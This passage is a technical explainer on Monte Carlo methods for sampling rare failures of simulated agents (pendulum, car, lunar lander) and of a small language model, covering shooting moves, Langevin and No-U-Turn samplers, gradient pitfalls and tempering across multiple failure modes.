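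The standard "shooting" move picks a random time, may slightly alter the state there, and runs the dynamics forward and backward from that point. *Preserving Correlations Between Trajectories for Efficient Path Sampling* (Gingrich and Geissler, 2015) describes it as one of the most general and effective ways to produce a trial path. Few agent simulators can run backward, so a tester uses only the forward half. The sampler keeps the run up to a random step and redraws the rest from the nominal model.

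The nominal model cancels from the acceptance ratio here too. The candidate's density is the density of the kept part times that of the new ending. The probability of proposing the candidate also includes the density of the new ending, and the reverse move includes that of the old one. If every cut point is equally likely, the chain accepts the candidate exactly when the new run fails.

Suppose a failing sequence in the example has pushes that sum to 21.1, spread evenly over the run. If the sampler redraws the last five, the first 20 contribute about 16.9 and the new ones must add at least 3.1, which five standard normal pushes do about 8 per cent of the time. Redrawing only the last push succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and redrawing the last 13 succeeds about 0.3 per cent of the time. With a uniformly random cut, the chain accepts about 6 per cent of candidates, but three quarters of those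 change at most the last three pushes. The chain accepts a candidate that changes any of the first 13 pushes only about once in 2,600 steps, so the sampled failures vary at the end long before they vary at the beginning.

Short regenerations at least take little compute if the simulator can restart from a saved state, since redrawing five pushes takes a fifth of the compute of a full run. *Enhanced path sampling using subtrajectory Monte Carlo moves* (2022) takes this further by moving through a series of short partial paths before completing a full one. In its illustration, four short pieces and one full path replace five full paths. But if the chain rejects the completed path, it returns to the last full one, and the simulation done since then is wasted.

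Testers might prefer to cut the run near its critical moment, for example just before a car's closest approach to a pedestrian. The critical moment of the new run may come at a different step, so the probability of choosing that cut differs between the move and its reverse, and the acceptance ratio must include both probabilities. *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024) tested methods that favour certain cut points and found that they converged to the correct distribution of paths once the ratio included these probabilities. Methods that move the cut point in small steps still explored slowly, because the cut sometimes drifted away from the critical region and the chain rejected many paths in a row until the cut drifted back.

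### When similar noise gives different runs

The 25 pushes add up, so similar sequences have similar sums. In a real simulator, changing an early disturbance also changes how the agent and the other vehicles respond to everything that follows. This matters more in longer runs.

Gingrich and Geissler compared ways of keeping a new path near the old one, using a walker whose position is a running sum of normal steps, like the vehicle in the example. One way is to pull the new path toward the old one at each step by a fraction k of the gap between them. The acceptance rule must correct for this artificial force, and the average penalty in the log acceptance ratio grows by about 2k/(2 − k) per step. With k = 0.1, their formula gives a penalty of about 2.1 for 25 steps and 105 for 1,000. Choosing among several short trial segments, with a preference for those that stay near the old path, also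 produces a penalty that grows in proportion to the length of the run. The Crank-Nicolson step, which they call noise guidance, has no penalty at any length.

They then asked whether similar noise still produces similar runs. In a simulated fluid of 400 particles that repel one another, the old and new paths moved apart exponentially, even when the two noise sequences were almost identical. They had more success with a model of a magnet, a 40 × 40 grid of spins that each point up or down. At first, one random number picked a spin and another decided whether to flip it, and runs with nearly the same numbers drifted apart. They then added a random number that decided whether to push the chosen spin up or down. The model's statistical behavior stayed the same, apart from some idle moves, but runs with nearly the same numbers now stayed close throughout the simulation. Even runs that began in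 very different states became similar.

The way a simulator turns random numbers into events can therefore determine whether a chain works, even when the nominal model is the same. If a driver's action is random, two runs should stay closer together when each number selects "steer left" or "steer right" than when it selects "continue" or "reverse the last action". An agent that corrects disturbances also helps, because its runs tend to come back together. Dense traffic, where one late braking manoeuvre changes what every other driver does, may behave more like the fluid.

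In chaotic systems, the steps may have to be extremely small. In one test in *Precision shooting* (2008), sampling was most efficient when the change in momentum at the cut was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and about equally efficient anywhere from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻²⁶⁰. Over that range, smaller changes were accepted more often but produced paths more similar to the old ones, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled.

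Crank-Nicolson moves can also fail when reaching the rare outcome requires one large coordinated change to the run. Guéneau, Schorlepp and colleagues (2026), in *Large Deviations in Switching Diffusion*, simulated a particle whose speed of diffusion changes at random times, and sampled the rare runs that end very far away. In one regime, a single long interval between changes accounts for much of the distance. They first tried subset simulation with Crank-Nicolson moves but abandoned it because the chains mixed poorly on long runs. Their replacement starts from an artificial path that already contains one long interval, and uses moves designed for the problem, including one that picks two intervals and redraws their displacements while keeping the sum fixed.

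The same idea solves much of the 25-push example. Each move picks two pushes with sum S, redraws the first from a normal distribution with mean S/2 and variance 1/2, and gives the remainder to the second. The total never changes, so the new run always fails and the chain always accepts it. These moves quickly change the pattern that Crank-Nicolson steps change slowly, but a few ordinary steps are still needed to vary the total. This requires knowing that only the sum matters, which a tester with a black-box simulator doesn't know.

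### Path sampling on a language model

A language model also produces a random sequence, generating one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied transition path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They fixed a 16-token prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest and studied completions of 100 tokens.

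They wanted to know how often a model built to write easy text produces text that is very hard to read. Their main observable, the quantity on which they condition, is the automated readability index:

$$\phi = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43.$$

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. They studied the log-probability of the completion as a second observable. They set no failure threshold and sampled from a softened target, p(x)e^(−λφ(x)), where p(x) is the model's own probability for the text. A negative λ favours hard text, and a positive λ easy text.

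The move keeps a random number of tokens from the start of the completion and has the model write the rest again. The model's probabilities cancel, just as the nominal model does for the pushes, and the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{-\lambda(\phi' - \phi)}\,\frac{L}{L'}\right),$$

where L and L′ are the lengths of the old and new texts. If λ = −0.5 and the index drops from 12 to 10, for example, the chain accepts a rewrite of equal length with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The length ratio is there because a particular cut has probability 1/L in the old text and 1/L′ in the new one. It equals 1 in their experiments, where every completion has 100 tokens. It would matter for a simulated car if the sampler stored each run only up to the moment of collision and chose the cut within that length.

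For each observable, they ran chains toward both extremes through ten increasingly strong values of λ, with 40,000 steps per chain at each value. They discarded the first tenth of the steps at each value, along with any value of λ at which parallel chains disagreed too much by the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. The chains generated about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as the team's 4.2 million independent completions. They then combined the chain samples with 200,000 independent completions to reconstruct the model's ordinary distribution.

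The independent completions covered only about the same range as the training data, which contain very few hard texts. The chains went well beyond that range and gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer. But the estimates for the rarest texts are rough. When the team compared the full chains with their first halves, some tail estimates differed by nearly as much as the estimate itself. The team concludes that these values are probably of the right order of magnitude.

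Many of the texts that scored as hardest to read were repetitive text rather than difficult prose. One described a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The index counts characters per word, so a long nonsense word scores as extremely hard to read. The model gave these texts a high probability, although nothing like them occurs in its training data. The chain had therefore found a real weakness of the model, but not the one the index was supposed to measure. A tester has to read the samples to notice this.

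Chains with a strong bias also often got stuck in repetitive text, because almost any rewrite was less extreme and the acceptance rule rejected it. Capping the index at 15 reduced the problem. The opening tokens rarely change, like the first pushes in the example. Dorman and colleagues suggest fixing this with models that can fill in the middle of a text. They also warn that a yes-or-no observable such as "unsafe" gives the chain no guidance, and propose replacing it with a smoother measure, such as a count of suspicious words. On four other prompts, the chains nearly always reached further into the tails than independent sampling.

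The method needs only the model's outputs, so Dorman and colleagues argue that outside researchers could apply it through a standard programming interface. The interface must let users continue a text from any point. Dorman and colleagues also note that others have used cut-and-regenerate moves on language models to get better outputs, for instance in machine translation. Other work runs Metropolis-Hastings chains over the prompts instead of the completions.

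Related methods for learned systems run a population of copies instead of a chain. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) runs many trajectories of a black-box agent in parallel and repeatedly drops the worst and duplicates the best, to imitate an agent that earns more reward. A tester could steer the same scheme toward failure by replacing the reward with closeness to failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) depends on a measure of progress toward the rare event, taken from the model's internal layers. For a single prompt, its estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ with one such measure and 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ with another, and each estimate was smaller than its reported spread.

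Delecki and colleagues, whose tests included a neural-network controller, used black-box methods only as baselines for a sampler that follows gradients.

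## Chains that use gradients from a differentiable simulator

In one run of the 25-push example, a black-box sampler gets only the sum of the pushes, say 3. A differentiable simulator also returns the gradient of the outcome with respect to the disturbances, which here shows that raising any push by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. A chain can use the gradient to propose moves toward failure instead of moving at random.

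### The gradient of a whole run

The chain follows the gradient of the log of a softened target, which has two parts:

$$\nabla \log q(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log w(x).$$

The nominal part of the gradient of the log target density can be computed without the simulator, and for standard normal disturbances it is −x. The weight part depends on the distance to failure D(x), so computing it requires applying the chain rule backward through the simulated run.

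Write sₜ for the state at step t, including any memory that the agent keeps. The agent receives an observation oₜ = h(sₜ, xₜ) and takes the action aₜ = π(oₜ), and the simulator computes the next state sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ). A small change in sₜ alters the next state directly and also through the agent's reaction. The two effects add up to

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s},$$

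and the disturbance itself has the effect

$$B_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}.$$

The influence of xₜ on a later state is then a product:

$$\frac{d s_c}{d x_t} = A_{c-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\, B_t.$$

If c is the step at which the run came closest to failure, multiplying this product by the derivative of D with respect to s꜀ gives the gradient for xₜ. The weight contributes no gradient for disturbances from step c onward, because they came too late to affect the closest approach.

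In the 25-push example, every A and B equals 1, so all pushes have the same influence. If the vehicle instead measures its offset at each step and steers back by a tenth of the measured value, A is 0.9, and B is 1 for a push and −0.1 for a measurement error. The first push passes through 24 corrections, so 0.9²⁴, or 8 per cent, of it remains at the end, while the last push remains in full. The gradient therefore makes the chain change the late pushes more than the early ones.

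Automatic differentiation software computes all these products in one backward pass through the run. Dawson and colleagues apply it to the dynamics, the policy and a renderer that produces the agent's camera images. The backward pass uses a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of the whole run. Some simulators find each new state by solving an optimisation problem, as is common when a robot handles objects. Differentiating the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients, so Dawson and colleagues recommend differentiating the condition that the solution satisfies instead.

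The agent has to be differentiable too. The lunar lander policy that Delecki and colleagues tested began as a lookup table, and they trained a neural network to imitate it. Failures caused only by the imitation would not occur with the original table.

### The Langevin step

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm is a random walk with a drift. With a step size η, it moves along the gradient and adds noise:

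$$x' = x + \eta\,\nabla \log q(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I).$$

The drift makes the move asymmetric, because a step toward failure is more likely than the step back. The acceptance probability therefore includes the densities of both moves:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{q(x')\,e^{-|x - x' - \eta \nabla \log q(x')|^2/(4\eta)}}{q(x)\,e^{-|x' - x - \eta \nabla \log q(x)|^2/(4\eta)}}\right).$$

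If the gradient is zero everywhere, the algorithm reduces to the ordinary random walk.

The acceptance step also corrects an error in the move itself, which is easiest to see on the nominal model alone. There the gradient is −x, so the move multiplies each push by 1 − η and adds noise of variance 2η. A variance of 1 becomes (1 − η)² + 2η = 1 + η², which is slightly too large. The Crank-Nicolson step does not have this error. Without the acceptance step, a chain with η = 0.1 would settle at a variance of 1.053, and its sums would reach 20 with probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times as often.

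For this target the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, exp(−η(|x′|² − |x|²)/4)). With η = 0.1, the Langevin chain accepts about 96 per cent of candidates, compared with 26 per cent for a random walk with the same amount of noise. With 2,500 standard normal entries, the Langevin chain still accepts about 58 per cent, while the random walk accepts almost none. To keep the acceptance rate steady as the number of entries grows, η has to shrink as the inverse cube root of that number, far more slowly than the random walk's noise variance has to shrink.

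### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn rule

A Langevin chain adds fresh noise after every short step, so it still wanders. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists introduced in 1987, keeps moving in one direction for longer. It treats the disturbance sequence as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random velocity v, with one standard normal number per entry. The particle then moves over a landscape whose height is −log q(x), so it accelerates toward likely regions. Its total energy is

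$$H(x, v) = -\log q(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}|v|^2.$$

The sampler simulates this motion with leapfrog steps of size δ. Each one changes the velocity for half a step, moves the position for a full step, and changes the velocity again:

$$v \leftarrow v + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla \log q(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \delta v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla \log q(x).$$

After several such steps, the sampler accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). It then draws a new velocity and starts again. The acceptance step corrects only the error of the finite steps, since exact motion would conserve energy and the sampler would accept every path. The acceptance formula needs no move densities because leapfrog steps preserve volume and retrace themselves when the velocity is reversed. A path of one leapfrog step is exactly a Langevin step with η = δ²/2.

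Under the nominal model, the exact motion is a rotation, x(t) = x cos t + v sin t. This is the Crank-Nicolson formula with noise fraction sin t, and a quarter turn replaces the old sequence entirely. On the softened target of the 25-push example, the gradient of the weight keeps the sum near the threshold while the other 24 directions rotate freely. With δ = 0.3, five leapfrog steps leave about 7 per cent of the old pattern of pushes. The Crank-Nicolson chain at h = 0.5 needed about 60 runs for each independent pattern. The Hamiltonian chain rejects some paths that cross the kink at the threshold, because the slope changes in the middle of a step.

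A narrower softened weight requires more leapfrog steps per path. Leapfrog steps become unstable when the step size δ exceeds 2 divided by the square root of the target's curvature. With the Gaussian weight, the curvature along the sum is 25/ε + 1, so a quarter turn takes at least 13 steps at ε = 0.1 and at least 40 at ε = 0.01.

The user also has to choose the length of the path. A short path gives a random walk again, and a full turn returns to the start. The No-U-Turn sampler, which Hoffman and Gelman published in 2014, chooses the length automatically:

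1. It draws a random velocity and takes one leapfrog step, forward or backward in time at random.
2. It doubles the path again and again, each time extending it forward or backward at random by as many steps as it already has.
3. It stops when the two ends of the path, or of any half that the doubling produced, begin to approach each other.
4. It picks the next state at random from the path, favouring states with low energy.

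The last step replaces the accept-or-reject decision. The direction is random so that every eligible state on the path had the same chance of producing that path. Otherwise, detailed balance would fail.

### Three agents against two black-box baselines

Delecki and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler to sample failures of three agents. They used the Gaussian weight and computed gradients through both the simulator and the policy. For each agent, they ran several chains of 1,000 samples from different starting disturbance sequences.

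Delecki and colleagues trained the pendulum policy, a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons, for a million steps. The pendulum's motor can exert a torque of 2 N m, and the disturbances are random torques with a variance of 0.1. They ran 10 chains.

In the pedestrian test, a rule-based driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The errors in the pedestrian's measured position and velocity have a variance of 0.1. The pedestrian's random acceleration has variances of 0.1 and 0.01 along its two axes. Without noise, the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely. The test used 20 chains.

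The lunar lander receives only noisy readings of its rotation rate, horizontal speed and altitude, and it estimates its state with a Kalman filter. It fails if it touches down faster than 6 m/s. It can fail in several isolated ways, so Delecki and colleagues searched for good starting points with particle swarm optimisation, a black-box optimiser, before running 30 chains.

The baselines were plain simulation and particle Gibbs, a black-box chain that simulates 1,000 partial runs together, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Particle Gibbs works well only if partial runs reveal whether they are heading for failure.

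| Agent | Sampler | Samples that fail | Mean log-likelihood of failures | Coverage score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No-U-Turn | 98% | −24.7 | 0.75 | 22 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | −21.4 | 0.0002 | 27 |
| | Plain simulation | 0.3% | −18.4 | 0.024 | 2 |
| Car | No-U-Turn | 78% | −2.0 | 0.020 | 40 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | −0.7 | 0.00001 | 40 |
| | Plain simulation | 0.05% | −12.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
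| Lander | No-U-Turn | 16% | 1.7 | 0.21 | 375 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 1.8 | 0.003 | 810 |
| | Plain simulation | 0.003% | 2.3 | 0.00002 | 13 |

The chains also found more varied failures. Both baselines found only car crashes caused by sensor noise, while the chains also found crashes in which the pedestrian changes course. In extreme cases, the car has already stopped and the pedestrian walks into it. In the lander's most likely failure, the altitude reading starts slightly too low and then jumps too high, so the lander doesn't increase its thrust at the critical moment.

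Delecki and colleagues state that their method samples failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines, but some of the reported speeds don't match the reported counts and times. For example, plain simulation found about 30 pendulum failures in 2 minutes, or 0.25 per second, but the reported speed is 1.2.

| Agent | Sampler | Failures per second, reported | Failures per second, from counts and times |
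|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No-U-Turn | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| | Plain simulation | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Car | No-U-Turn | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.0065 | 1.4 |
| | Plain simulation | 0.85 | 0.056 |
| Lander | No-U-Turn | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.000033 | 0.00015 |
| | Plain simulation | 0.17 | 0.0012 |

The last column assumes that every method drew as many samples as the chains, but Delecki and colleagues state this only for the pendulum and the car. Outside the lander, the largest mismatch is for particle Gibbs on the car. At its reported speed, it would have found about 16 failures in 40 minutes, but 17 per cent of 20,000 samples is 3,400 failures.

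The gradient-based chains have an even larger speed advantage in the recomputed figures than in the claim. On the pendulum, they produce failures about 30 times as fast as plain simulation. But plain simulation produces independent failures, so it would be the faster sampler there if fewer than one chain state in 30 were equivalent to an independent draw. Delecki and colleagues report no effective sample sizes.

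### Do the chains sample the failure distribution?

Failures found by plain simulation are exact draws from the failure distribution, so the chains' failures can be checked against them. The pendulum's 30 exact failures have an average log-likelihood of −18.4, with a standard deviation of about 3 and so a standard error of about 0.5. The chains' failures average −24.7, more than 11 standard errors lower. A typical failure from the chains is about 500 times less likely than a typical exact one.

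A rough calculation supports the exact draws. With 50 normal torques of variance 0.1, ordinary runs have an average log-likelihood of −13.4. If one direction in the space of disturbances determines whether the pendulum falls, as the sum of the pushes does in the 25-push example, and 0.3 per cent of runs fail, the failing runs average about −17.6.

The direction of the falls may explain the difference. In the chains' sample, negative falls average −17.4, close to both figures, while positive falls average −28.1. The overall average is −24.7, so about two thirds of the sampled falls are positive. If two thirds of real falls were like these positive ones, the exact draws would also average about −24.7.

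This probably happened because the chains were too short. A chain that starts with a positive fall may never reach a negative one in 1,000 steps, so the proportions in the sample would reflect the starting points. Some chains may also still have been far from the typical failures in their own direction. The 98 per cent failure share also suggests that the chains were too short, since it was too high for a converged chain at the upper end of the range of ε. The softened weight can't explain the result, since it treats all failures alike. Inaccurate gradients can't explain it either, because the acceptance step corrects for them in the long run.

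Differences in how the log-likelihood was computed may also contribute, because the published numbers contain at least one error. For plain simulation of the car, the highest log-likelihood (−12.35) is below the average (−12.05). The reported spread of 0.06 over about ten failures is also implausible, since six random numbers from a single time step would already give a spread above 1.5. So we can't answer the question from the car results, or from the lander results, where plain simulation found about one failure in 30,000 runs.

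The coverage score doesn't help either. It places a grid over the space of disturbance sequences and measures how far each grid point is from the nearest sampled failure:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, g)}{g},$$

where dⱼ is that distance, g is the grid spacing and n is the number of grid points. An additional failure can only raise the score, and the chains' 9,800 pendulum failures compete with 30 from plain simulation. The score also ignores probability. In the 25-push example, adding the sequence with one push of 20 and 24 of zero would improve it, although no vehicle will ever meet that sequence. A sampler that spread its failures evenly over the grid would beat one that drew exactly from the failure distribution.

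A better test would be quick for the pendulum. Plain simulation takes 2 minutes per 10,000 runs, so it would produce about 1,000 exact samples of failures in a little over an hour. Comparing these with the chains' failures would show whether both sets have the same proportion of positive falls and the same spread of log-likelihoods.

### A convergence bound and its conditions

Dawson and colleagues prove that a Langevin chain reaches RADIUM's target quickly under certain conditions. The cost must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Outside a ball of radius R, the log of the nominal density must curve downward by at least m in every direction. If m is larger than L, the chain comes within a distance ε of its target, in total variation, after a number of steps that grows at most as

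$$d^2 \ln(1/\epsilon),$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of entries. The distance ε here is the largest error in the probability of any event.

The hidden constant can be very large. The appendix of the conference paper by Dawson and Fan quotes the full bound from earlier work on sampling, which includes the factor exp(40LR²). If LR² = 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The prescribed step size also includes the factor exp(−8LR²), which makes it about 3,000 times smaller in the same case.

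The problem disappears for standard normal disturbances, since the log density has curvature 1 everywhere and R can be zero. But the condition m > L is then very restrictive. The nominal model's curvature exceeds the cost's everywhere, so the log target curves downward everywhere and can have only one peak. If an agent fails in two separate ways, the target needs two peaks, which the condition rules out. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the failures form a single group.

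RADIUM's version of the proof also bounds the curvature of the log weight by that of the cost, which omits the curvature of the exponential linear unit in the weight. In the 25-push example, with the sum as the cost, L is zero, but the log weight has a curvature of 25 just past the threshold. This curvature is downward, so it adds no extra peaks, but it requires smaller steps than L alone would require. The proof in the conference paper doesn't have this gap, because its weight is e^J.

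The theorem gives no corresponding bound for the random walk, so it doesn't prove that gradients help. The experiments also used far fewer than d² steps. The drone formation task has 1,280 wind parameters, so d² is about 1.6 million, but each chain took about 50 steps in each of 50 rounds.

### The cost of a gradient

Dawson and colleagues timed simulated runs with and without the backward pass.

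| Task | Without gradient (s) | With gradient (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
| Ten drones in formation | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Search, 12 robots against 20 | 0.0046 | 0.011 | 2.3 |
| Grasping from a depth image | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |
| Car on a highway, with camera | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Car at an intersection, with camera | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone among fixed obstacles, with camera | 0.39 | 1.77 | 4.5 |

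The ratios for the fastest tasks are rough, because their times varied a lot between trials. Even so, computing a gradient takes far less time than estimating it by changing one entry at a time. For the ten drones, the estimate would take 1,281 runs, or about 13 minutes, instead of 0.7 seconds.

Hamiltonian chains use many gradients per sample. In the experiments of Delecki and colleagues, each sample took 11 times as long as a plain run for the pendulum, 13 times for the car and about 29 times for the lander.

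The benefit for Langevin chains is less clear. Dawson and Fan found that gradient-based chains needed as few as half as many iterations as gradient-free ones, but each iteration typically took two to three times as long, so the two effects usually roughly cancel. The advantage was greater in tasks with more dimensions, where Dawson and Fan say it makes up for the extra time. However, they measured how quickly the repaired designs improved, not how accurately the chains sampled failures.

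### When gradients mislead

Even an exact simulation of a collision can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose a point falls toward the floor at speed 1, without gravity, and bounces up at the same speed. Starting it slightly higher delays the bounce, so it ends lower after a fixed time. But a simulator with fixed time steps reverses the velocity at a whole step. A tiny increase in the starting height doesn't change which step that is, so the computed final height goes up by the same amount. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) shows that smaller time steps don't fix this sign error.

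Many robot simulators instead treat contact as a stiff spring. Paulus and colleagues tested MuJoCo XLA, a widely used simulator of this kind, by throwing objects onto a surface. At the default time step of 0.002 seconds, the gradients fluctuated wildly when the contact was stiff. Smaller steps do help here, but using them throughout would be too slow. They therefore let the step size adapt, which reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. They also smoothed parts of the collision detection.

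Objects that don't touch give no contact gradient. If a billiard shot misses the black ball, a small change in the shot has no effect on that ball's final position. The same would happen in a test where one vehicle must first hit a second and push it into a third. To get a gradient, Paulus and colleagues add small artificial forces between separated objects, but only in the backward pass, so the simulated motion stays realistic.

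Long runs create another problem, because the gradient contains a product with one factor per step. If each factor is 1.1, the effect of a disturbance 100 steps before the end is multiplied by about 14,000, while at 0.9 the effect almost vanishes. The product grows in chaotic systems, so nearby runs can have very different gradients.

Sampled gradients can have low variance and still be inaccurate. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate this with a steep S-shaped curve. Nearly all sampled points lie on the flat parts, so the gradients are nearly all close to zero and miss the steep rise in between. Their remedy is to switch to an estimate that uses only outcomes when the outcomes vary much more than the gradients can explain. On standard robotics tasks, though, they got strong results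 without this check by weighting the gradient-based and outcome-only estimates at each time step according to their variance. They conclude that high variance is often the bigger problem in practice.

Softer contact gives smoother gradients but makes the simulator less realistic. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance at several levels of contact stiffness, then tested it in a different simulator. After training with the softest contact it fell in all 20 trials, and after training with the stiffest it never fell. A tester who samples failures in a soft simulator may also find failures that couldn't happen in reality and miss ones that could. To keep contact stiff, Aditya and colleagues simulate ten slightly shifted copies of the robot whenever the contact force exceeds 400 newtons, and average the results.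 In their tests this reduced the variance of the gradients, while training with ordinary gradients stalled at low reward.

All three studies concern training a policy, where a wrong gradient can produce a worse policy. A wrong gradient does less harm in a sampler. In a Langevin step, any fixed function of x can replace the gradient, as long as the acceptance formula uses the same function in both directions. Leapfrog steps also stay reversible and volume-preserving with any such function. A poor gradient then slows the chain, but the long-run distribution stays correct if the acceptance step evaluates the true target.

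Some remedies would break this protection if a sampler adopted them unchanged. Aditya and colleagues average copies that are given new random shifts each time, so the forward and reverse moves would use different gradients. The averaging also changes the simulated motion, and therefore which disturbance sequences cause failure. A sampler could avoid both problems by fixing the shifts in advance, using the averaged run only to compute the gradient, and using an ordinary run for the acceptance step.

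Cameras also cause jumps, when one object comes into view from behind another. In Dawson and colleagues' camera tests, an existing method that uses plain gradient optimisation did no better than a black-box one, and they suggest that this was because the renderer's gradients were poor. Their own sampler did better on some tasks, which they credit to its acceptance step, because that step can reject the large moves that poor gradients cause. They also blur the scene to smooth the gradients.

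If the gradient at the current state is very large, the chain proposes a huge jump every time, rejects it, and stays where it is. Alternating gradient steps with Crank-Nicolson steps avoids this, because the Crank-Nicolson steps can still move the chain when the gradient is useless. The combination preserves the target distribution as long as each kind of step does. Before starting, a tester can also check the gradient against finite differences on a few runs, as Paulus and colleagues did.

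## Agents that fail in several separate ways

So far the vehicle in the 25-push example can fail only by drifting too far to the right. Suppose there is also a wall on the left, so that a run fails if the pushes sum to −22.5 or less. The right wall is 4 standard deviations from zero and the left wall 4.5, so a run hits the right wall with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the left wall with probability 3.40 × 10⁻⁶. The right wall therefore accounts for 90.3 per cent of failures. Each wall has its own failure mode, and a good sampler has to find both and draw from them in proportion to their probabilities.

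### Why a chain rarely crosses

A chain on the failure distribution rejects every sequence between the walls, so it can only cross from one wall to the other in a single step. A Crank-Nicolson step with noise fraction 0.5 from a failure with sum 21.1 proposes a candidate whose sum has mean 18.3 and standard deviation 2.5. The left wall is more than 16 standard deviations from that mean, so the chance of reaching it is below 10⁻⁵⁹. Even at a noise fraction of 1, which amounts to rejection sampling, the chance is only 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

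A softened target lets the chain walk through safe runs, but still gives them very low probability. If D is the distance to the nearer wall and the barrier is exponential with β = 1, the density is lowest near a sum of −1.25, midway between the walls, where it is about 1/590,000 of its value at the right wall. Gradients don't help, because they point to the nearer wall and so push the chain back toward the one it left. A Hamiltonian path that starts at the right wall needs a leftward velocity of more than 5 standard deviations to cross the low-density region, which happens about once in eight million paths.

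A tester who knows something about the problem's structure can solve this with a special move. In the example, the move flips the sign of every push. The nominal density stays the same, so the chain accepts the flip exactly when the new run fails. A flip from the left wall always succeeds, since a sum of −22.5 becomes 22.5. A flip from the right wall succeeds only if the sum is at least 22.5, which is true of 10.7 per cent of the failures there. Flips in the two directions are equally frequent when 10.7 per cent of the right-hand share equals the whole left-hand share, which gives the correct ratio of 9.3. With a real vehicle, the move would mirror the whole scene, and most roads and software aren't symmetric enough for that.

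### Many starting points

Delecki and colleagues handle separate modes by running many chains from different starting points, and they recommend more chains for problems with more modes. Suppose a tester starts ten chains in the two-wall example, five at each wall. The chains find both modes and explore each one well, but half of the pooled samples are left-wall failures, although their true share is 9.7 per cent. The pushes sum to −1.2 on average in the pooled sample, compared with 16.8 in the failure distribution, and running the chains for longer would not correct this.

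A chain can run without knowing P(fail) because P(fail) cancels out. For the same reason, a chain that never crosses between the walls gives no information about the proportion of failures at each. That proportion depends on the probability of failing at each wall, and the chain runs without using either probability.

Starting the chains at random points still puts an arbitrary proportion of them in each failure mode. If the chains start from ordinary runs and move toward the nearer wall, about 60 per cent will end up on the right, because that is how many ordinary runs have a sum above −1.25. For the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues chose each chain's start with a separate swarm search of five particles and 100 iterations, so the number of chains in each mode depended on where the searches ended. The one-number example in the same paper, with failure beyond 5 on either side, doesn't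 reveal the problem because its two tails are equally likely, so an even split happens to be right.

### Tempering from the nominal model

Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, on targets that range from easy to hard, and lets them exchange states. In the two-wall example, the targets can be p(x)e^(−βD(x)) for increasing values of β. At β = 0 the target is the nominal model, so every step can be an independent draw.

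| β | Density midway between the walls, relative to the peak on the right | Share of the target on the left side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no dip | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1/44 | 23% |
| 1 | 1/590,000 | 13% |
| 3 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 10% |
| no limit (failure distribution) | 0 | 9.7% |

From time to time the sampler proposes that two neighbouring chains swap their states. If the milder chain has strength β₁ and state x₁, and the stricter chain has strength β₂ and state x₂, it accepts the swap with probability

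$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(\beta_2-\beta_1)(D(x_2)-D(x_1))}\right).$$

The nominal densities and the unknown normalising constants cancel in the acceptance ratio for a swap. The swap is always accepted if the milder chain's state is nearer to a wall. If the milder chain has β = 0.5 and a state 6 from a wall, and the stricter chain has β = 1 and a state 1 from a wall, the swap is accepted with probability e^(−2.5), or 8 per cent. A chain at the strictest level can therefore receive a left-hand state that crossed the middle at a mild level. The swaps preserve every level's target distribution, so the left-hand share at each level settles at the value in the table.

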